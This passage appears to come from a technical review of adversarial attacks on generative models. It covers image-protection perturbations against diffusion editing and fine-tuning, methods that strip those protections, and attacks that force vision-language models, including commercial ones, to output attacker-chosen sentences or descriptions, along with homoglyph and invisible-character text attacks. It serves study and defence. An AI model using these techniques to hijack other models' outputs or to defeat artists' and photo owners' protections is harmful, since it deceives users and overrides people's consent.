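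L(θ, x) = E‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖₂².

Suppose one number in the code is 1.2, aₜ is 0.5 and the noise is −0.4. The mixture is 0.707 × (1.2 − 0.4), or 0.57. If the network predicts −0.3, the squared error is 0.01, and removing the predicted noise gives 1.1 instead of 1.2.

To create a picture, the model starts from a random code and repeatedly removes some of the predicted noise (100 times in the tests by Salman and colleagues). The decoder then turns the result into an image. To edit an existing picture, the model starts from a noisy version of that picture's code. It can also keep part of the picture fixed. In one example, the prompt moves two men from a tennis match to a wedding, and their heads stay the same.

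A model must learn from examples before it can imitate a particular person or artist. DreamBooth, a popular method, fine-tunes the network on a few photographs with a prompt such as "a photo of sks person", so that the meaningless word "sks" comes to stand for that person. Textual inversion leaves the network unchanged and learns only a vector for the new word. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes with fewer computing resources by training small matrices added to the network's weights. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that a forger can copy an artist's style with as few as 20 works and less than 20 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card.

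### PhotoGuard's two attacks on editing

PhotoGuard, the tool by Salman and colleagues, offers two targeted attacks. The encoder attack moves the picture's code towards z\*, the code of an unrelated image such as a plain grey square:

minimise ‖Enc(x + δ) − z\*‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The picture still looks normal to people, but the model starts its edit from a code similar to the code for the grey square. The prompt still affects the result. Given the prompt "two men in a wedding", the model produced a damaged picture of men in wedding suits.

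The diffusion attack covers the whole editing process f, including the prompt, and pulls the finished edit towards a target image t:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − t‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

This also removed the suits. But passing the gradient back through every denoising step took more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card has, so the researchers used only a few of the steps.

They scored both attacks by comparing 60 edits of protected pictures with the same edits of the originals. Lower similarity means more disruption.

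| Change to the picture, up to 16/255 | PSNR between the edits | SSIM between the edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 19.2 dB | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 14.9 dB | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 13.6 dB | 0.50 |

Salman and colleagues call the edits after random noise "almost identical" to the originals' edits, but a similarity score of 19.2 dB indicates a large difference by the usual standards. The attacks lowered the score by a further 4 to 6 dB. An edit with a low score can still look realistic, so the example pictures, which do look unrealistic, are important evidence. The team searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the original, then used the same seed for the protected picture. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but a forger who got a bad result could try other seeds.

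An encoder attack can also be untargeted. *DCT-Shield* (2025) describes EditShield, a tool that pushes the protected picture's code as far as possible from the original's.

### AdvDM and the noise-prediction error

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, start from a different definition. For them, an adversarial example for a diffusion model is a picture that the model considers very unlikely to be real, so the ideal δ minimises the probability p_θ(x + δ). Nobody can compute that probability in practice. Their method, AdvDM, therefore raises the training loss:

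maximise L(θ, x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The search is a form of PGD that draws new noise at each step. By default, it takes 40 steps of size 1/255 within a budget of 8/255.

The substitution is a heuristic. The training loss is an upper bound on −log p_θ(x), so lowering it raises the minimum probability the picture can have under the model. Raising the loss doesn't guarantee that the picture becomes less probable, so the case for AdvDM depends on experiments.

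In one experiment, the researchers used textual inversion to learn from photographs of aeroplanes and then generated new aeroplane images. They scored these images by FID and precision. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images and rises as the sets become less alike. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble the training photographs.

| Budget | FID | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
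| No perturbation | 54.0 | 0.659 |
| 2/255 | 54.5 | 0.295 |
| 4/255 | 116.8 | 0.090 |
| 8/255 | 186.1 | 0.037 |
| 16/255 | 217.1 | 0.015 |
| 32/255 | 240.3 | 0.001 |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, precision falls by more than half while FID barely changes, so whether that budget counts as effective depends on the score used. Most of the effect is present by 8/255. Increasing the number of steps from 40 to 1,000 also strengthens the effect, raising FID from 186 to 212, but it increases the time per picture from 6 seconds to nearly 3 minutes.

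A protection that works against one task may fail against another. Xu and colleagues compared protections on photographs of faces, using DreamBooth with LoRA and a budget of 4/255. AdvDM had the opposite of its intended effect, raising the similarity between the generated faces and the real person from 0.69 to 0.76. *Mist* (2023) reports that PhotoGuard's method works against image-to-image editing but fails against textual inversion. Mist's combined loss is meant to protect against both.

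### Anti-DreamBooth's nested problem

AdvDM attacks the model as it is now, but a forger who uses DreamBooth will change the model's weights. Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, include this training in the objective:

maximise L(θ\*, x₁) + … + L(θ\*, xₙ),

where θ\* minimises L_DB(θ, x₁ + δ₁) + … + L_DB(θ, xₙ + δₙ), and ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every photograph.

L_DB is the loss that DreamBooth minimises. The forger trains on the protected photographs, and the owner wants the resulting model to be bad at predicting noise on the clean ones. One optimisation problem sits inside the other, so measuring the effect of a single set of perturbations exactly would require a full training run, which took 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics card. The best of the team's methods approximates the solution by repeating three steps:

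1. Copy a stand-in for the forger's model and fine-tune the copy on clean photographs of the person.
2. Use PGD to perturb the photographs to be protected, raising the copy's noise-prediction error.
3. Fine-tune the stand-in on the perturbed photographs, as the forger would.

The team tested the method on 50 people from a collection of face photographs, with four protected pictures each. A detector checked whether each generated picture contained a face, and if it did, a face-recognition network measured how similar that face was to the real person. The table also shows the typical change per pixel value, calculated from the PSNR.

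| Budget in the paper | PSNR of protected photo | Typical change, in steps out of 255 | No face found | Identity match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0 | 7% | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 48.7 dB | 0.9 | 8% | 0.58 |
| 0.03 | 38.4 dB | 3.1 | 44% | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 34.6 dB | 4.8 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 28.8 dB | 9.3 | 76% | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | 26.0 dB | 12.8 | 80% | 0.15 |

Changes of about one step out of 255 gave almost no protection. At the default budget of 0.05, the model usually failed to produce a face, but the typical change was nearly five steps, which some viewers would notice. The same budget was less effective on a second dataset, CelebA-HQ, where the identity match fell only from 0.68 to 0.50.

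Judging by the PSNRs, the team seems to have measured its budget of 0.05 on pixel values from −1 to 1, which would make it about 6/255. A later paper also uses 0.05 but gives it as 12.75/255. The same stated budget may therefore allow quite different amounts of noise.

In one study, 40 participants looked at six generated pictures of each person. Without protection, they judged an average of 4.72 to be of good quality and 3.70 to show the right person. With protection, the averages fell to 0.42 and 1.16, so about one picture in five was still recognisable.

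Protections against face swapping also alter images visibly. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that one existing attack succeeded 12% of the time at a budget of 0.02 and 49% at 0.05, with increasingly visible noise. The paper's own method stays at 0.02 but also changes the lighting of the face. It minimises the similarity between the original and altered faces, as measured by several face-recognition networks, so the image's owner doesn't need a copy of the face-swapping model.

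### Perturbations in training data

PhotoGuard is an evasion attack on a trained model, while protection against DreamBooth is closer to poisoning. Textual inversion falls between the two, because the model's weights stay fixed but the embedding for the new word is learned from the perturbed pictures.

An owner who perturbs a picture to protect it from being used in training has to guess which base model, prompt and other pictures the trainer will use. Van Le and colleagues found that perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked on versions 2.0 and 2.1, but all three versions belong to the same model family.

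Clean photographs in the training set weakened the protection much more. The identity match was 0.33 when all four photographs were protected, 0.43 when one was clean, 0.53 when two were clean, and 0.63 without any protection. This makes it hard to protect people who already have unprotected photographs online.

### Steering a model towards another face

Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory*, prefer targeted to untargeted protection. Untargeted protection damages the generated pictures, but they may still contain traces of the owner's face. Targeted protection makes the model generate a clean picture of a different, chosen person, which hides the owner and is also evidence that the forger trained on the protected photographs.

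Van Le and colleagues had tried targeted versions of Anti-DreamBooth, but the best reduced the identity match only from 0.63 to 0.57. Lee and colleagues think this approach fails because it computes each perturbation from the model's state at a single moment, so the effect fades as training continues. Their method, TAFAP, first fine-tunes a model on photographs of the target person and saves the weights after every step. It then picks a saved step i, trains from there on the protected photographs for k = 8 steps, and compares the two sets of weights:

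loss = ‖W′ᵢ₊ₖ − Wᵢ₊ₖ‖₂² / ‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − Wᵢ‖₂².

W′ stands for the weights after training on the protected photographs, and W for the weights saved from training on the target's photographs. The loss is 0 if both sets of photographs lead to the same weights, and 1 if training on the protected photographs leaves the weights unchanged. The method repeats this 2,000 times, each time starting from a randomly chosen step and adjusting the perturbation to lower the loss.

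| Protection | Match with the owner | Match with the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Targeted Anti-DreamBooth | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Mist | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| ACE, a successor to Mist | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| TAFAP | 0.20 | 0.39 |

TAFAP was the only method that clearly redirected the model, and the detector found a face in every resulting picture. Lee and colleagues used only the targeted part of each rival method, so the table doesn't rank the complete tools. Some of their pictures blended the two people. If the target is a real person, a malicious picture would show that person instead of the owner.

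### Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze protects an artist's style. It computes a small change that moves a painting's internal representation towards a different style, so that a model trained on the altered paintings learns the wrong one. Shan and colleagues developed it with professional artists and asked artists to judge the results, because they considered success too subjective for an automatic score. Of the artists surveyed, 92% found the changes small enough not to spoil the work, and 93% rated the protection successful. The success rating was 87.2% when an artist had altered only a quarter of their online works.

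That last figure is much more encouraging than Anti-DreamBooth's results with clean photographs. The tasks differ, since a forger may capture a face but miss a painter's style. Artists may also notice stylistic errors that others would overlook.

*Nightshade*, by the same group, is a poisoning tool that corrupts what a generator learns about particular prompts if a company trains it on the altered pictures. *Nightshade* (2023) suggests that such tools could encourage companies and owners to negotiate licences for training data. To do this, a tool has to make unlicensed pictures costly to use, but it doesn't have to stop every forger.

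### Removing the perturbation

Within months of PhotoGuard's release, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) showed that saving a protected picture as a JPEG let a forger edit it while keeping the original subject. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation. Salman and colleagues had warned that cropping, rotation or filters might have this effect.

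Tests by the makers of two other protections support the same conclusion. The table shows identity matches after someone processes the protected photographs and then trains a model on them.

| Processing | Anti-DreamBooth: owner | TAFAP: owner | TAFAP: target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
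| Gaussian blur, 7 × 7 pixels | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Clean photographs, unprocessed | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

Van Le and colleagues write that processing "slightly weakens" their defence, but JPEG compression at quality 50 undid about three quarters of its effect on the identity match. They point out that the generated pictures still had poor quality scores. Blur and compression alone may have caused the low scores, and the test included no clean photographs processed the same way.

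Lee and colleagues also tested resizing. Shrinking the protected photographs to half size and enlarging them again raised the match with the owner to 0.50, close to the unprotected level, so the protection no longer hid the owner well. The match with the target was still 0.23, and this remaining trace could serve as evidence of misuse.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough independent test of protective perturbations in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They protected works by five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, then trained models on them. Crowd workers compared each picture these models generated with one from a model trained on unprotected works. They would prefer the picture based on protected works half of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked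 perfectly.

The most effective countermeasure, "noisy upscaling", uses two standard operations. The forger adds Gaussian noise to the protected picture, then runs it through a diffusion model that enlarges images. The makers of Glaze had tested a similar method that used JPEG compression instead of noise, and reported that Glaze withstood it. Hönig and colleagues found that the enlarging model magnifies the flaws left by JPEG compression. The model handles Gaussian noise well because its training images contained such noise.

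With noisy upscaling, people preferred the forger's picture more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever tool protected the works. The rate was similar for historical (42.2%) and contemporary (43.5%) artists. Even when the forger did not try to remove the perturbation, people preferred 30% of the pictures from models trained on Glaze-protected works. The researchers calculated that Glaze's original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%. They attribute the gap to small differences between the two teams' fine-tuning programs.

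The protection may still have had some effect, since 40% is below 50% and some artists were much better protected than others. Hönig and colleagues also report that a forger who tries four methods and keeps the best picture does better than a model trained on clean works. But if the same votes were used to choose the best picture and to score it, the result is inflated. With five voters per picture, four methods that each truly reached 40% would score about 62% this way by chance.

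### Replies and later removal methods

The makers of Glaze had criticised an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, because its evaluation relied on automatic scores and it worked poorly on contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues designed their study to address both points. The study's crowd workers may know little about art, but the researchers reply that such people may be an artist's customers, and that most of the artists they approached did not want to take part. After the researchers shared their results, the Glaze team released version 2.1, which, unlike version 2.0, protects against the specific methods in the study.

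*LightShed* exploits the wide availability of Glaze and Nightshade, which had 8.8 million downloads by June 2025, according to Paradowski (2025) in *Light in the darkness*. Anyone who has the tools can produce as many pairs of clean and protected pictures as they like and train an autoencoder on them to reconstruct the perturbation. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the last step as subtracting the reconstructed perturbation δ̂ from the protected picture x, which gives the cleaned picture x − δ̂. This works because the perturbations are more regular than the pictures they are added to.

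LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade-protected pictures and flagged no unprotected ones. Detection alone might suit an artist, since a company that discards every flagged picture is no longer training on the artist's work. But LightShed can also remove the perturbations, which undermines Nightshade more because the company can then train on the pictures. The University of Cambridge reports that the LightShed researchers published their method to warn artists about these weaknesses.

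*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) uses FLUX, a general-purpose image generator, to remove the perturbations, so a forger may not need to train a special network.

Zhu and Huang (2026), in *A Low-Rank Defense Method for Adversarial Attack on Diffusion Models*, leave the protected pictures as they are and change the model. They treat the protection as the attack and its removal as the defence. Ordinary LoRA adds a product of two small matrices, BA, to a weight matrix W. Their method adds a second branch, B′A, and a small network that estimates the probability λ that the input is perturbed. For an input x to that layer, the output is

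Wx + s(BAx + λB′Ax),

where s is a fixed scale. For clean pictures, λ should be near 0, which switches the second branch off. Zhu and Huang first trained these parts on clean and perturbed pictures, then fine-tuned the model on pictures protected with ACE. FID fell from 154 to 101 on CelebA-HQ faces and from 133 to 95 on landscapes, so the generated pictures were closer to clean ones. FID doesn't measure whether a face belongs to the right person, and ACE was the only protection they tested.

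*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (November 2026) trains a diffusion model to produce perturbations and applies random clean-up operations during training. The resulting perturbations resist light processing such as JPEG compression, without extra computation per picture. They may not resist methods like noisy upscaling or LightShed, which change the picture much more.

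### Why the forger has the advantage

The owner of a picture has to choose a perturbation before publishing it, while a forger can choose a method afterwards. The owner cannot improve the protection on copies that people have already downloaded, and uploading a better-protected version doesn't help much because an internet archive may hold the old one. Glaze 2.1 therefore does nothing for works that artists published with earlier versions. Hönig and colleagues add that a protection has to work for every artist and every way of training a model, while a forger needs only one method that works on one artist.

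The forger also benefits because the protected picture must still look right. If people can recognise the face or style in it, the information is still there, and a model that processes images more as people do could learn from it. A larger perturbation may hide more from current models, but it spoils the picture. *DCT-Shield* describes this trade-off for JPEG compression, where a larger perturbation budget makes the protection more durable but leaves visible noise.

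Image owners and forgers also need different access to the model. *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that most of the strongest image editors are available only as online services, so an owner cannot calculate gradients on them and must rely on a perturbation made on another model to transfer. Van Le and colleagues did disrupt one such commercial service. Noisy upscaling changes only the pictures, so a forger can use it with any service that allows fine-tuning.

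A weak protection may still stop a casual forger who never tries to remove it. No study discussed here measures how common such forgers are. But Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust a tool will publish work they would otherwise have kept offline.

Salman and colleagues recognized the timing problem in 2023 and proposed a remedy that depends on the developers of image generators. A developer would offer image owners a service that adds perturbations to their pictures, then train each of its new models to respond to the old perturbations, in effect planting a backdoor on the owners' behalf. Pictures published years earlier would then stay protected against that developer's new models. A forger could still use a model from a developer who had not joined the scheme.

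## Models that answer an image in words

A vision-language model takes a picture, usually with a question, and replies in text. An image encoder turns the picture into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its content), and a language model uses them to write the reply. Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked one such model, OpenFlamingo, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. OpenFlamingo's image encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that give a picture and a matching caption similar embeddings.

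The language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, based on the image x and the tokens so far. The probability of a reply y with m tokens is the product

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x).

The model chooses each token of its reply by classification, with the vocabulary as the set of labels. The whole reply is more like a generated image, because there are many possible outputs and more than one can be right. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ replies of ten tokens, and many of them can be right for the same picture, such as "a dog on the grass" and "a puppy on a lawn". An attacker can therefore reuse the loss from attacks on classifiers, but has to compare the meanings of replies to know whether the attack worked.

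### Raising the probability of a chosen sentence

To make the model write a sentence t, the attacker can solve

minimise −[ln p(t₁ | x + δ) + … + ln p(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁, x + δ)] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

which is the cross-entropy loss added up over the tokens. The model has to choose the attacker's token at every step, so longer sentences tend to be harder. Schlarmann and Hein counted a success only if the reply contained the exact sentence. The table shows their results after 500 steps.

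| Target sentence | Success at 1/255 | Success at 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Please reset your password" | 51.7% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.0% | 83.8% |

More computation also makes attacks more likely to succeed. In a test on 100 photographs with a perturbation size of 1/255, the success rate was 12% after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. People in Redgrave and Czajka's bird survey almost always missed changes of that size.

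An untargeted attack instead raises the loss for a correct caption. At 1/255, this lowered OpenFlamingo's average CIDEr score from 84.0 to 9.6. CIDEr measures how many word sequences a caption shares with captions written by people, and gives rarer sequences more weight. At 4/255, the score was 1.7, lower than the 3.0 that human captions get when shuffled among the photographs. As with MRI scans, the error with the greatest loss isn't always the most misleading. At 1/255, the model described a herd of horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. At 4/255, it sometimes just repeated "spider web", which readers would easily recognize as wrong.

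Robust training can help models resist these attacks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that targeted attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against LLaVA, another open model, when it used its original CLIP encoder. Existing robust encoders resisted small perturbations but mostly failed at 8/255. The paper's own training methods suppressed the attacks and kept the captions good.

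### Moving the image's embedding

These attacks need gradients from the whole model. Against a commercial model, an attacker has to rely on transfer from a public image encoder. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, tried two objectives:

maximise f(x + δ) · g(t), or maximise f(x + δ) · f(xₜ), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here f is the image encoder, g is the matching text encoder, t is a target description, and xₜ is a picture of the target, which an image generator can make from t. The dot product is large when two embeddings point in the same direction. Both objectives resemble the latent attack on autoencoders.

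Matching the target text directly appears more effective on the encoder under attack. On one CLIP encoder, images perturbed this way had a similarity of 0.570 to the target text, compared with 0.302 for images matched to a picture. But clean pictures made from the target text scored only 0.313, so the text-matched images probably exploited a quirk of that encoder. Matching a picture transfers better to other models, according to *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), and later attacks use this approach.

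The embedding attack gives the attacker less control over the wording. It can make a model describe a sports car, but it isn't designed to produce a particular sentence.

### How researchers score the reply

An exact match is a fair test when the attacker wants specific words, such as a web address. It is too strict for embedding attacks, because a reply can describe the target in different words. Li and colleagues used two looser scores, which later papers also use.

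For the keyword matching rate, people label each target picture with a few keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and a language model checks which of these keywords the reply matches. For the judged success rate, the model under attack describes both the altered photograph and the target picture, and a language model rates how similar the two descriptions are in meaning, from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counts as a success.

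The table shows how their attack, M-Attack, scored on 100 photographs with a budget of 16/255.

| Model | At least one keyword | More than half | All keywords | Judged success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 54% | 13% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 75% | 53% | 11% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% | 3% | 29% |

The same attack on GPT-4o thus succeeds 95% or 13% of the time, depending on the score. The judged score is lenient. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) instructs the judge to ignore fine details and to give a high score even if one description contains extra information, as long as it doesn't contradict the other. If the original shows a dog and the target is a birthday cake, "a dog beside a birthday cake" could count as a success, although the model still saw the dog. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) still uses the 0.3 threshold.

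A reply can also match a common keyword such as "person" by chance, or contain all the keywords but relate them wrongly. Keyword rates from different papers are not directly comparable because the rules differ. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* counts keywords that a reply only implies. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) has a language model pick nouns from the target's caption and also accepts synonyms.

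A test that checks only whether the reply changed can be far more misleading. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) altered photographs to try to make four open models repeat phrases such as a web address. Of 6,615 replies, 66.4% differed from the reply to the unaltered photograph, but only 0.756% contained anything related to the target phrase, and just two contained the phrase. BLIP-2's replies never changed, while the other models' replies nearly always did.

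The gap arises partly because the attack passes the phrase through a CLIP embedding, which loses much of the wording. Schlarmann and Hein's direct attack had no such step and often produced the exact sentence. Liu and Lao say they checked their judge against a "human labeller", which was in fact another language model, Claude Opus 4.7.

### Targeting fine detail

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) improved M-Attack in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They first posted the paper in February 2026 and later added results for newer models.

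At each step, the original M-Attack takes a random crop of the altered photograph and a random crop of the target picture and brings their embeddings closer. Matching the whole images produced the highest similarity on the public encoders but fooled commercial models least often. Cropping makes the attack reproduce the target's details in many parts of the photograph.

This method is limited because the gradients from two overlapping crops have almost nothing in common. Many image encoders divide a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so shifting the crop slightly changes the contents of every patch. The new version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from ten crops at each step and carries some of this information over to later steps. It crops the target only slightly and adds two similar pictures as extra references, so the goal varies less. It also uses four CLIP encoders with three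 different patch sizes.

The main tests used 100 pairs of photographs and targets, 300 steps, and a budget of 16/255. The last column shows a separate test with a smaller budget.

| Model | M-Attack, judged success | M-Attack-V2, judged success | M-Attack-V2, all keywords | M-Attack-V2 at 4/255, judged success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% | 20% |
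| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 18% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 47% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 35% | 20% |

The new method is clearly better on the GPT-6 models, but the exact rates are uncertain. Another test of GPT-6 Luna, apparently with the same settings, gave 58% instead of 76%. On 1,000 pairs, the rates for the three GPT-6 models were 52% to 61%. Adding two public models of other kinds to the four encoders raised these rates to between 73% and 83%, so the main results are not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

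The keyword scores may also include accidental matches. The 2023 attack by Zhao, Pang and colleagues had a judged success rate of at most 3% on the first two GPT-6 models and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but 13% to 17% of the replies matched at least one keyword. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the replies of every model in the table, including its own.

An attacker without access to the model's weights needs a much larger perturbation budget. Schlarmann and Hein, who had the weights, could often force an exact sentence at 1/255, whereas M-Attack-V2 rarely changes even the subject of a GPT-6 model's description at 4/255. At 16/255, people told to look for the change spotted 42% of the altered images, so it is no longer reliably imperceptible.

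Cleaning up the image can also stop the attack, but in tests on GPT-4o, JPEG compression left the success rate at 97%. A diffusion model that adds noise to the image and then removes it reduced the rate to 72% at a light setting and 7% at a strong one. The strong setting comes close to generating a new image, so it may also destroy details that an honest user needs.

### Hiding where a photograph was taken

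Vision-language models can often use the buildings, plants and light in a photograph to work out where it was taken. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a perturbation to protect photographs from this. The method uses GeoCLIP, which gives photographs and map coordinates comparable embeddings, to move the photograph's embedding towards that of a false location.

The method has no Lp budget. It passes the photograph through Stable Diffusion and adjusts the latent representation a little at each denoising step. Penalties for rough texture and altered edges keep the result close to the original. A perturbation counts as small if the photograph still looks natural enough, and similar enough to the original, to share. Three raters scored the results above 4.85 out of 5 for both naturalness and similarity, but three people are too few to establish that the changes are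 imperceptible.

Success is easier to measure when a reply names a place than when it gives a general description, because the place can be converted to coordinates and the error measured in kilometres. The table shows the percentage of guesses within each distance of the true location, before and after protection, for everyday photographs of people in private spaces.

| Model | Median error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
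| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 → 53.7 km | 19% → 2% | 59% → 33% | 89% → 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.1 → 41.2 km | 19% → 2% | 57% → 36% | 80% → 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.1 → 26.4 km | 18% → 3% | 61% → 46% | 99% → 86% |

The protection usually hides the street, but it often fails to hide the city and seldom hides the wider region. Average errors make the protection look stronger than it is. Gemini's average error rose from 31 to 343 km while its median error rose by only 8 km, so a few very wrong guesses account for most of the increase in the average.

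In a smaller test, resizing and JPEG compression did not weaken the protection, but cleaning the images with a diffusion model did. The cleaning reduced GPT-5's average error from 194 to 50 km, compared with 20 km for unprotected photographs.

An optional version repaints houses, trees and other plants to hide the region or country. In a test on some of the photographs, the models named the right country every time before the change and 50% to 85% of the time afterwards, depending on the model. This change is only loosely an adversarial perturbation, because a model that correctly identifies the repainted plants will get the location wrong, and a human expert might too.

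### When the input is text

An attacker can raise a pixel value by 1/255, but characters and tokens are discrete, so the attacker cannot expect a tiny step along the gradient to produce another valid text. A reader can also see any ordinary edit, however short.

Counting edits, as the L0 norm counts altered values, doesn't show whether a text has kept its meaning. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" reverses the meaning with one edit, while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and preserve it. Researchers therefore usually require the altered text to keep its meaning. Zhao, Pang and colleagues trace this work from early attacks on models that judge whether a text is positive or negative to later attacks that do more than replace single words.

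Such changes are label-preserving at best, since a reader who compared both versions would see the difference. Someone also has to decide whether the meaning has stayed the same, which is the oracle problem again. Replacing "inexpensive" with "cheap", for example, may turn praise into criticism, and then a model that changes its answer has made no mistake.

Another constraint is that the text must look the same. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look identical in most fonts, but a computer stores them as different characters. A zero-width space is invisible. An attacker can use such characters to change the tokens the model receives while the text looks exactly like the original to a person, which is as close as text comes to an imperceptible perturbation. These changes are easier to undo than changes to pixels, because software can delete invisible characters and replace many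 look-alikes before the model reads the text.

Neither constraint applies to an attacker who writes the whole input. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), describes optimised text inputs that can also steer language models.
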